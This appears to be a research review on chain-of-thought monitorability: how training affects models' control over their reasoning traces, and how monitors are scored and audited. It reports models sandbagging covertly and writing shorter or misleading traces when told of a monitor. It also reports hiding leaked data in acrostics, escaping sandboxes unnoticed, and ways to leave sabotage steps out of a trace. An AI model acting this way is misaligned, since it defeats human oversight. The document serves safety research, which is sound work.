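An experiment at METR gives one of the clearest before-and-after measurements of models' control over their reasoning traces. A small amount of training on traces was enough to raise their control score. The researchers didn't train the models on outputs, so the experiment can't settle whether a model that learns to obscure its outputs gains control over its reasoning.

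### Fine-tuning on 240 edited traces

In April 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model first solved problems with no instruction about its reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian then added one of the six ReasonIF instructions to each prompt and edited the trace to comply with it.

Four of the edits were mechanical: capitalizing every letter, deleting every comma, adding a disclaimer at the end, and wrapping the trace in JSON. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the other two, translating traces into the required language and shortening them to fit a word limit. The limit was 70% of the original length and GPT-4.1 aimed for 85% of the limit, so a 1,000-word trace came down to about 600 words.

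The models then learned to reproduce the edited traces through supervised fine-tuning. The main results come from versions saved after 240 examples, or only 60 weight updates of four examples each. On CoTControl, a suite the models hadn't trained on, average control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. All four models improved, and the gpt-oss models improved more than the Qwen ones.

The choice of test questions is unlikely to explain this. With 900 questions, a gain of average size in a single model has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. However, each model was fine-tuned only once, on edited traces. Fine-tuning another copy of each on the unedited traces would show how much of the gain came from the edits.

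The gains on CoTControl varied a lot by model and by instruction. The largest came from instructions to reason in a given letter case, to leave out certain words and to repeat supplied sentences. Compliance fell for the instructions to stay under a word limit and to ignore the question while reasoning. In one example, the original gpt-oss-120b kept its reasoning under 43 words, but the fine-tuned version didn't.

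This failure is odd because the word limit was one of the six instructions in the training data. Perhaps a model can learn to drop commas one token at a time but has to plan ahead to meet a word limit, and the shortened traces didn't show any planning. The other failure is easier to understand because every training trace was about its assigned problem, so none showed a model how to think about something else.

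ReasonIF and CoTControl both include an instruction to reason in capitals. When Nishimura-Gasparian removed it from CoTControl, the average gain fell only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. But some of the remaining instructions are nearly as close to the training data. Writing in lower case is much like writing in capitals, and repeating a supplied sentence is much like adding a disclaimer. Leaving out a word is less like anything the models practised, since the nearest edit was deleting commas. It is also closer to what a model would do to evade a monitor, so the gain on that instruction is the most informative of the three.

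### A latent ability or a new skill

Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that the ability was already latent in the models and that fine-tuning brought it out. Sixty updates seem too few to teach a model a new way of reasoning. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b reasoned in French on the problem where the original model had only written that it should. The original evidently understood the instruction and presumably knew French.

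Van Deventer and colleagues provide further support, because they raised compliance without changing any weights. Even a single compliant token at the start of the trace raised compliance substantially, and the models complied still more when the prompt also contained the instruction.

Their results also suggest how the fine-tuning might have worked. Compliant openings did little to help models leave out a word, but examples of compliant traces in the prompt generally helped. Fine-tuning on 240 compliant traces may have much the same effect as showing the model a few of them in the prompt, which would fit the gain in leaving out words.

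If the ability is latent, a developer could bring it out by accident. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks it unlikely that frontier developers would train for control directly, but plausible that small accidental pressures on the trace could raise it. The fine-tuned models still failed more than nine times out of ten, so this worry shouldn't be overstated. The experiment also didn't cover long conversations or agents that use tools, where a model would have more to hide.

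A companion experiment could test for transfer by making the same six edits to the final outputs and training only on the output tokens. If control over the trace rose by close to 5.9 points, that would show that skill at shaping outputs had carried over. A rise of only half a point would suggest that METR's result reflects the effect of direct training on traces more than how easily models gain control in general.

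### What reinforcement learning adds

Outcome-based reinforcement learning is more relevant to transfer, because its reward depends on the output. In its study of how each stage of training affects monitorability, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase CoT controllability. It linked better no-CoT reasoning to base models that predict text better and to some changes in architecture, so a developer who slowed one of these trends would not necessarily slow the other.

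This agrees with the case of GPT-6 Astra, whose control over its trace rose especially during reinforcement learning, apparently with no significant direct pressure on the trace. Rewards on outputs can therefore probably raise control, at least in a frontier model. But not every reinforcement learning run will necessarily do so, and the term covers many different rewards. A single run may reward a frontier model for solving mathematics problems, following users' instructions and refusing dangerous requests.

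Training a model to follow instructions in its outputs could plausibly raise its control over the trace, because the model might come to treat a user's instructions as applying to everything it writes, including its reasoning. Control might instead rise because a more capable model has more capacity to spare for a formatting rule while it solves a problem. Training one copy of a model only on mathematics and another only on instruction following would help separate these explanations. If control rose equally in both, practice with instructions would be an unlikely cause.

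Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained almost exactly this set of models, with separate copies for mathematics, code, science and instruction following. They studied how well a monitor could read the traces, but not how well the models could control them. Running CoTControl on such copies would be an inexpensive next step.

Reinforcement learning might also lower the score in some runs. Xiong and colleagues link it to a narrower range of responses, and a model that almost always starts its trace with "Okay" will fail many tests of control. For four kinds of instruction, Van Deventer and colleagues found that about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule at the first token. If training made the model even more likely to start with "Okay", measured control could fall while the model's control over the rest of the trace stayed the same.

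Gemini 3.1 Pro is another reason not to assume that control over the trace comes from training for it. Cheng reported in October 2026 that it had more control over its trace than any other current model. Google released it before CoTControl existed, so can't have trained it for that benchmark, but might have trained it on similar instructions. A commenter also pointed out that the model seems unusual in other ways.

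### Habits that pass from one model to the next

Developers can use an earlier model to write the starting data for a new one. The earlier model writes traces for a large set of problems, the developer discards those with wrong answers, and the new model learns to reproduce the rest token by token. It learns whatever those traces have in common, including their stock openings and what they leave out. Checking answers won't filter out these omissions, because a trace can leave something out and still end in the right answer.

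In METR's experiment, the models wrote the traces used for fine-tuning before the instructions were added, so those traces never mentioned the instructions. After fine-tuning, the models generally discussed their instructions less. This change was unintended, but it would make a controlled trace harder to spot.

Filtering can also make an omission much more common. Suppose that, in the worksheet example, the earlier model writes 80 candid traces and 20 silent ones. As before, the output discloses the printed answer after 90% of the candid traces and 20% of the silent ones. The developer wants discreet outputs, and so discards every attempt whose output discloses it. That leaves

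candid traces: 80 × 0.1 = 8

silent traces: 20 × 0.8 = 16

The filter checked only the outputs, but the share of silent traces in the data rose from 20% to 67%. If a new model learns this mixture exactly and the developer repeats the process with the same disclosure rates, the next dataset will be 94% silent. A reward on outputs selects for silent traces in the same way, but filtering works faster because the new model trains directly on the traces that pass the filter.

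An earlier model might pass on control in the same way. If one prompt in a thousand tells the model how to reason in a dataset of a million traces, an earlier model that followed 0.3% of such instructions would supply three compliant traces, while one that followed 61% would supply 610. Those 610 traces are more than twice as many as METR used, but they would be mixed with much more data of other kinds, so the effect would probably be weaker. This could partly explain OpenAI's finding that model-generated data can increase control.

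*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests that later reinforcement learning does not wipe out what the starting data taught. It compares models that went straight into reinforcement learning with models that first trained on expert traces. One score measures how much the answer depends on the trace, and another measures whether a verifier can work from the trace alone.

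| Expert traces before reinforcement learning | Dependence of the answer on the trace, at the end | Verifiability from the trace alone, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Even two or eight traces brought the second score to between 0.45 and 0.5. In a task about manipulating a matrix, a model with this head start listed its steps and the intermediate matrices instead of restating the question in general terms. A few dozen traces at the start can therefore shape how a model reasons long afterwards. The tests involved good habits and didn't concern concealment, but there is no obvious reason why bad habits would fade sooner.

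*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Under its assumptions, reinforcement learning strengthens all the successful strategies the starting model already has, so it largely preserves that model's behavior. Supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the examples, so its effect depends heavily on the teacher model. In the experiments, which used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a smaller Qwen model lost relatively little of its earlier abilities, while a Gemma model, from a different family, lost much more.

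This theory is about strategies for solving problems, but the same reasoning applies to a habit of leaving things out of the trace. If traces that leave things out earn the same reward as candid ones, reinforcement learning favours neither, and the new model keeps whatever mixture it started with.

A model that inherits this kind of omission has learned only a habit. To inherit control over its trace, it would need examples in which the trace changes with the instruction. Developers could check a dataset for both by counting how often its traces follow instructions about reasoning and how often they omit information that affected the answer.

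### When traces only become clearer

A trace can become more informative without the model gaining any control over it. Xiong and colleagues measured how informative traces were by putting hints into test questions and having a monitor judge from each trace whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score, based on *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, multiplies the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% would score 0.60.

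The reward covered only the accuracy and format of the response. The table gives the average change in score for two small models, with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The late gain is measured from the best score in the first 300 steps.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
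| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early in training. Better performance didn't cause it, since the models mostly kept getting better at their tasks while the gains in monitorability shrank. In the larger model, training on science made the traces considerably less informative on tests involving code and tests of deliberate underperformance.

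Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models giving more uniform responses and attending more to the prompt. The answers did not become more dependent on the traces. This explanation makes sense for a test with hints, because the hint is in the prompt, and a model that attends more to the prompt is probably more likely to mention it. The gains have little to do with being able to change the trace on request.

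Adding instruction-following training as the final stage raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller one. But practice at following instructions could also plausibly give a model more control over its trace. The same training could make traces more informative in ordinary use while making the model better at changing them when it has a reason to. If so, a developer who tracked only the first effect would conclude that monitoring was getting safer and miss the model's increased control.

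*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its trace. The method is also meant to avoid making the model better at selectively controlling how legible the trace is, which the paper treats as a separate goal. The right test is to measure both monitorability and control, before and after training, because a better monitorability score alone can't show that control stayed the same.

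### When traces only become stranger

Traces can also become harder to read without any deliberate concealment. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language drift, in which a model's writing moves away from ordinary human language. They define it as the KL divergence between human writing and the model's writing, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

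drift = average over prompts of Σ P(text) × log [P(text) / π(text)]

Here P is the probability that human writers would produce a given trace and answer, π is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers every possible text. Drift is zero if P and π always match.

An invented example shows why a reward on the answer puts no limit on drift. Suppose human writers describe a step in the worksheet sum as "five plus seven" 99% of the time and as "zib" 1% of the time. If the model writes "five plus seven" half the time, the drift is about 0.6. If it uses that wording 1% of the time, the drift is 4.5, and at 0.01% the drift is 9.1. The drift keeps rising as the ordinary wording gets rarer, but the model's reward stays the same as long as it still answers 12.

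Supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model's traces can drift from the example traces. If the examples nearly always use "five plus seven", a model that almost never uses it will have a very high loss, which training then reduces. Sullivan and Koller prove, under general assumptions, that drift has a finite maximum under supervised fine-tuning but not under outcome-based reinforcement learning. However, if an earlier model with strange habits wrote the examples, fine-tuning will keep the new model close to those habits rather than to ordinary English.

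They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and take this as a sign that readable traces may reduce performance. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its definition of drift includes the answers. If people get a sum wrong 10% of the time, a model that never gets it wrong has infinite drift by this definition, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller reply that on tasks people usually fail, a model with human-like traces would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers. But it could instead consistently write the correct reasoning that people produce only occasionally.

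DeepSeek's experience is better evidence that training a model to write readable traces can reduce its performance. Its early model mixed English and Chinese in its traces. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the traces easier to read but somewhat reduced performance.

To see whether drift occurs in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school arithmetic, each five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. They cut each trace off at various points and had other small models guess the answer that followed without seeing the question. Poor guesses mean the trace is hard to follow. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

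Sullivan and Koller think this happened because the task was new to Llama and Gemma. Before training, Qwen's first answers were already right on about 61% of the problems, and much of what it had to learn was to stop writing after it had answered. Llama and Gemma got less than 10% right and had to find new ways to solve the problems. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and one dataset. The comparison is also with models trained on neat worked solutions, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow than they were before training.

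Different runs of the same Llama or Gemma model also had trouble following one another's traces, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. This is hard to reconcile with deliberate control, because a model that has drifted may keep writing in the same odd way when the instruction changes, instead of adjusting its trace to match.

Drift, like a habit of omission, can still distort a test of control, because a model whose vocabulary has changed might never write "overlap" in its reasoning, even without the instruction. Researchers can check for this by running the same questions without the instruction and counting how often the word appears. They can also ask the model to reason in plain English. If it can, its strange style is at least partly under its control. Otherwise, the style is probably a by-product of training.

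### Training signals compared

The ratings in the last column concern control over the trace, except where they name another effect.

| Training signal | Observed effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces edited to follow instructions | Average control rose from 2.9% to 8.8% on another suite (Nishimura-Gasparian) | Good for a modest rise: four models improved, with one run each |
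| Reinforcement learning at frontier scale | Can raise control (OpenAI); GPT-6 Astra's rose especially at this stage | Moderate that it happens, weak on which rewards cause it |
| Traces written by an earlier model | Can raise control (OpenAI); starting traces can shape later reasoning | Moderate that it happens, weak on how |
| Reinforcement learning on instruction following | More informative traces (Xiong and colleagues) | Moderate for clarity in two small models, none for control |
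| Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks | Traces harder to follow than after fine-tuning (Sullivan and Koller) | Weak to moderate for drift, none for control |
| Penalties on the trace | More misbehaviour that the trace doesn't mention | Strong for omission, weak for general control |
| Penalties on the output for disclosing a shortcut | Small models also left the shortcut out of their traces on new tasks | Moderate for omission, none for general control |

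## When control over the trace hides something that matters

Control over the trace becomes dangerous when a model can use it to leave out information the monitor needs. A model that can reason in capitals on request isn't necessarily harder to monitor, because the monitor can still read its reasoning. How much a model can leave out depends largely on whether it could do the task without writing out its reasoning.

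### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model needs no written reasoning to copy the printed 12 from the child's worksheet, so it can leave its trace empty or fill it with anything. Suppose the worksheet instead has no printed answer and asks for the product of two numbers too long for the model to multiply without writing down the partial products. The model can choose the language and layout of this working, but it will get the answer wrong if it leaves the working out. A monitor checking whether the model did the multiplication would find the evidence in the trace.

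OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a harder version of this. While working on a software task, the model had to secretly solve a mathematics problem and hide the numerical answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read its traces and actions detected the extra mathematics every time. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed some problems that it usually solved when they were its only task.

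The test favoured the monitor because its instructions were to look for irrelevant mathematics, which also stands out in a coding task. A secret task that resembled the official one would probably be harder to spot.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, needs much less writing. A model only has to recognise the right answer to a multiple-choice question and pick another. When OpenAI told both models to sandbag on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the prompt also told the models to evade detection, a monitor reading only the traces caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. Neither model needed to write its plan down, so the difference probably comes from Astra's greater control over its trace. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

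OpenAI infers from results like these that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehavior that needs no reasoning trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a trace can help with a forbidden task without revealing it. It compares the model to a revolutionary who knows the secret police read her notebook but can still write train times in it. Similarly, a model planning sabotage could write out how a piece of software works, as an honest model might, and leave only the last step unwritten. The need for written reasoning therefore exposes a step only if the model can't do it unwritten and a monitor would recognise it as part of the misbehavior.

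### Scoring a monitor

Xiong and colleagues based their monitorability score on one from Guan and colleagues, called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate covers the cases the monitor should flag, such as cheating, and the true negative rate covers those it should clear. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product. Guan and colleagues square it so that failures count for more.

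Suppose a model copies the printed answer in 40 attempts at the worksheet and works out the sum in 160. A monitor reads the traces and flags 30 of the 40 and 8 of the 160. Its true positive rate is 30/40 = 0.75 and its true negative rate is 152/160 = 0.95, so

g-mean² = 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71

A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

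Now suppose the model learns to leave the printed answer out of its traces, and the monitor flags only 4 of the 40. The score drops to 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10. The monitor's accuracy is still 78%, because most attempts were honest and it cleared nearly all of those. A coin toss would score higher, at 0.25, but the monitor still flags copied answers twice as often as honest ones, so a score below 0.25 doesn't mean the traces are useless.

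The score also doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cheating attempts and 99% of honest ones always scores 0.98. Its F1 score, another common measure, would be 0.99 if half the attempts were cheating but only 0.66 if one in a hundred were. Training changes how often a model misbehaves, so F1 could fall during training even if the traces stayed just as informative.

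To calculate either rate, researchers need to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to find out:

- In a *process* test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find it.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the result gives the behavior away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated.
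- In an *intervention* test, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and compare many attempts with and without the change.

Intervention tests are the hardest to score. If a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, the hint accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points, or about two thirds of the hinted answers, but nobody can tell which ones.

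### Trace length, model size and reinforcement learning in 2025

Guan and colleagues tested frontier models in late 2025 and found most of them fairly easy to monitor. A monitor given only the trace did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer, and a monitor given everything generally did best.

Longer traces were usually more monitorable. One likely reason is that a longer trace gives the model more chances to mention something. If each paragraph had a 20% chance of mentioning the printed answer, 89% of ten-paragraph traces would mention it, compared with 36% of two-paragraph traces.

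Model size mattered too. A developer could often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computing power overall. Guan and colleagues call this kind of sacrifice a "monitorability tax". Their result makes sense if the smaller model has to write down steps that the larger one can do internally.

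Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at the scale they studied. The score on one sandbagging test fell late in a frontier training run, but they traced the fall to a flaw in their own method.

They ran each question 30 times with a reason to sandbag and 30 times without, and kept every question where the model did worse with the reason. Even when the reason has no effect, the model will do worse with it on about half of all questions by chance. Late in training the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being penalized for missing sandbagging that mostly hadn't happened.

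The corrected method uses 60% of the attempts to select questions with a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions pass this selection, too few to report. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that the traces stayed informative after that point. Researchers also have less misbehavior to test a monitor on as a model's behavior improves.

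### Solving problems without a trace

The better a base model (the model after pretraining) predicts text, the greater its no-CoT capability, as OpenAI found in November 2026. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower for better predictions:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the actual next token)

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as though it were always choosing between eight equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence of the same strong correlation and asked all frontier developers to publish figures for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

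A plausible explanation is that ordinary text skips steps. A textbook may print a result without the working, and a model can predict that result well only if it can calculate it in a single pass. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so if the relationship is causal, ordinary progress in pretraining will make written reasoning less necessary even if no grader penalizes a trace or an output.

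Researchers express no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without a reasoning trace. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5's horizon at roughly three minutes across 43 benchmarks, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019.

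Astra broke that trend. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra on competition mathematics. Astra's figure is more than eight times Sol's, an increase that would have taken about three years at the earlier rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in December AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and the earlier models it had tested at no more than about 6.

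AISI warned that Astra's first result might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* makes this less likely to explain the whole jump. It used 37 benchmarks, not only mathematics, and put the horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. But even 8 minutes would exceed the same team's median forecast for 2028, which was just over 7 minutes, based on data up to April 2026.

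*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a less systematic test with questions that take several linked steps to answer. Astra did much better than Sol, and its output contained no reasoning and its reasoning token count was zero. It still failed some of the hardest questions, as one would expect if it really was working without a trace.

A model with a longer horizon can leave a plan out of its trace without any skill at obfuscation. Suppose a forbidden shortcut would take a person ten minutes to work out. A model with a horizon of 3.6 minutes would probably need to write down some of the plan to find the shortcut, and a monitor could read what it wrote. A model with a horizon of 31 minutes would probably find it without writing any of the plan down. It wouldn't need a code, the ability to avoid a word on request, or any idea that someone was reading.

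This complicates any test of transfer from outputs to traces. If a model's traces become less informative after training that targets its outputs, the model may have learned to be evasive, or it may have become good enough at the task to stop writing out the steps. Researchers could check by measuring how well the model does the task without a trace before and after training. If that performance hasn't changed but the traces mention less, greater capability can't be the explanation.

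### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card reports a substantial decrease in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability. On the tests by Guan and colleagues, a monitor reading only the traces scored lower for Astra than for Sol for most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, more of them empty or nearly empty, which left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI thinks Astra is less inclined to write out its reasoning and also has less need to.

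In two of the tests, Astra's traces were less informative even when the researchers compared long traces of similar length, so length doesn't explain everything. One test concerned destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a medical question. In the medical test, the added opinions changed Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of them, which makes the traces misleading rather than just too brief. In another test, Astra tended to describe a way around a coding restriction as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the restriction. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate.

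Another experiment is harder to explain by capability alone. The researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that saw only the trace caught every successful attack. When they added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much shorter traces and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort had no trace. Astra's no-CoT capability let it attack without writing out its reasoning, but it used that capability more when told about the monitor.

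A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every attack. On the tests by Guan and colleagues, Astra's actions and final outputs were more revealing than Sol's. In one case, both models had instructions to leak confidential figures while writing up a conference. Sol hid the figures subtly, for example in acrostics, while Astra usually put them in encoded comments that were easy to notice.

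So the model with far more control over its trace was worse at hiding information in its output. If skill at concealment transferred freely between the two, we would expect the opposite. This is only one task and two models, and Astra might have been able to hide the figures better if it had tried, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a single general skill is responsible for both.

Monitors that see only actions also have weaknesses. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes under such a monitor. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all test episodes, so its undetected escapes come to about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the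 most complicated actions.

### Disputed causes

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline to the model's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. This explanation doesn't identify what in training caused those changes. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher who led the 2025 position paper on monitorability, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. He didn't think direct pressure on the trace or changes in architecture caused it.

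*Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes him, accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. It suggests other possible causes. Astra's pretraining data may have contained many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, which could have taught the model what to leave out. The model also uses recurrent depth, which means it passes information through some of its layers more than once before writing a token.

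Recurrent depth weakens the argument that models need to write things down, because each extra pass lets the network take more dependent steps before writing one as text. Astra reportedly uses only a little recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the effect is small. The system card states with confidence that architecture didn't cause the rise in *controllability*, but architecture could still have contributed to the rise in no-CoT capability, as some architectural changes did in OpenAI's November study.

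Spillover from rewards on outputs could also have made the model less candid in its traces. Spillover would explain the misleading rationales better than the empty traces, which greater capability is enough to explain. Comparing versions of Astra before and after reinforcement learning, at equal no-CoT capability, would show how much of the decline capability doesn't explain.

### Can an evaluation detect what a trace leaves out?

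One objection to all these measurements is that researchers can't read what a model didn't write. Guan and colleagues concede that when a model with a reason to sandbag gets a question wrong, nobody can tell from that attempt alone whether it sandbagged without mentioning it or made an honest mistake. Omissions that don't affect the tested behavior wouldn't lower the score.

A model might also behave differently when it is being tested. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable, monitors caught less of its cheating on impossible coding tasks, but Astra couldn't make itself more monitorable than usual when asked. A model with this kind of control couldn't easily inflate its score on the test. But it could reason as usual during the test and reveal less in its reasoning after release. The score would then overstate how monitorable the released model is.

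Researchers can still show that something is missing from a trace without reading the missing part. If the code passes an impossible test, the model must have cheated, so a trace that mentions no cheating has left it out, and the score falls. The tests have detected real changes this way, including the decline in Astra and the effects of deliberate pressure on the trace. Guan and colleagues add that a trace doesn't have to be complete. If a model omits 2 × 2 = 4 from a long multiplication, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working.

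This reply is convincing for behavior that researchers can check independently. It is much weaker for an aim the model hasn't yet acted on, such as wanting power, because researchers have no result to compare with the trace. Guan and colleagues hope that tests on harmless properties will partly indicate how well monitors would detect harmful ones, and they found some correlation between the two in the models they studied. But models have little reason to hide harmless properties. A model that hid its aims but wrote openly about its theorems would do well on the harmless tests and still mislead its developers.

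Researchers can estimate how much reasoning a model could leave out of its trace by measuring what it can do without one. In a single answer, Astra's limit is tasks that take a person around half an hour. An agent can take hundreds of actions, so it may be able to divide a longer plan into pieces short enough to work out silently. It would then have to store its intermediate results somewhere, such as in its files or commands, and a monitor would need to read the agent's actions as well as its trace to have a chance of catching them.

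## Training choices that keep the trace readable

Developers can't easily stop a capable model from solving more problems without writing out its reasoning, but they have more influence over whether training discourages it from writing reasoning it otherwise would. The simplest measure is to keep the trace out of the reward by showing graders only the final output.

### Keeping traces out of the reward

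Hiding the reasoning trace from graders keeps training from directly rewarding or penalizing what the model writes there. Google's two small runs are good evidence that this helps, since mentions of hacking became rarer when graders saw the thoughts and held steady when they didn't. The drawback is that when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in a trace, the developer can't penalize the plan and has to fix the task or the grader instead. The traces may also become harder to read, because the developer can't reward the model for writing them clearly, as DeepSeek did when its model mixed languages.

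Hiding traces from graders does not stop spillover through selection or shared weights. In the worksheet example, the grader saw only outputs but still created pressure against candid traces.

Keeping graders away from the traces doesn't guarantee that they stay readable. GPT-6 Astra's traces became less informative, apparently without significant direct pressure from graders, though this may be due more to the model's capability than to spillover from training on its outputs. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year trace monitoring very probably won't be able to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for, and finds no promising backup plan.

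A developer can also influence the trace by choosing which tasks to train on. Xiong and colleagues found that training on extremely hard tasks produced almost none of the gain in monitorability that medium-difficulty tasks did. Letting the model write longer responses during training could also shrink the gain, even when it improved performance. These results come from small models, but they suggest that a developer who pushes for the best benchmark score could lose some monitorability even if no grader ever reads a trace.

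### Auditing what the grader receives

Anthropic and OpenAI both graded traces by accident, so a policy against it needs checking. Redwood Research suggests having someone read 100 random samples of the exact text that goes into the reward. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, as in Claude Mythos Preview's training, the chance that at least one of the 100 shows it is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

At the 1.5% rate OpenAI found for GPT-5.4 Thinking, checking 100 samples has a 78% chance of catching at least one case. But Claude Opus 4.6's earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require checking about 30,000 samples, which would need software such as OpenAI's automatic detection system.

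Anthropic's larger error affected only a few kinds of task, so sampling from every training environment separately makes sense. Redwood Research adds that some of the auditing could focus on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. The person reading the samples also has to know that graders aren't supposed to see the trace, which may not have been clear at Anthropic.

Another check is to alter only the trace and see whether the reward changes. If a program such as a set of unit tests computes the reward, a single change in the reward proves that it depends on the trace. A language model's scores vary between readings of the same text, so the auditor has to look for an average difference too large for this variation to explain. Suppose the model's score for the same text has a standard deviation of one point, and mentioning the printed answer lowers the score by 0.1 points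 on average. It would take about 800 pairs of traces, with and without the mention, for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

The auditor should try different kinds of alteration to the trace, because a grader that reacts only to talk of power won't react to reworded arithmetic. The auditor should also try making the trace longer, because a penalty on the length of the whole response puts pressure on the trace even if no grader reads it. Someone who inspected only the graders' prompts would miss this penalty.

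In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research asks for the average difference between the scores of graders that see the trace and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This number would show roughly how much of the reward depends on the trace, which matters more than how many traces the graders saw.

These audits take little time. Redwood Research, which admits it is speculating about Anthropic's internal processes, estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of weeks. Auditing is harder before the first production run, when the developer may not yet have a representative sample of environments. No audit of this kind will catch reasoning that a model writes in its reply, because graders are supposed to read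 the reply.

### One model to reason and another to answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a "shoggoth/face" arrangement in which one model (the shoggoth) reasons and another (the face) reads the reasoning and writes the answer. The pressure to be polite and discreet applies to the face, since the shoggoth writes nothing for users to see. In *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), Kokotajlo briefly mentions the idea as one of several follow-ups to OpenAI's experiment with penalized traces, and asks whether it would change the results.

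Splitting reasoning and answering between two models prevents spillover through shared weights, but selection continues if the reasoning model still trains on the finished answer's score. To stop selection too, the developer could reward the reasoning model only for solving the task, or freeze its weights while training the answering model. Rewarding only task success works best where a program can check it. For an essay or a piece of advice, a grader can hardly separate the answer's success from its wording, so a penalty meant for the answering model could also affect the reasoning model.

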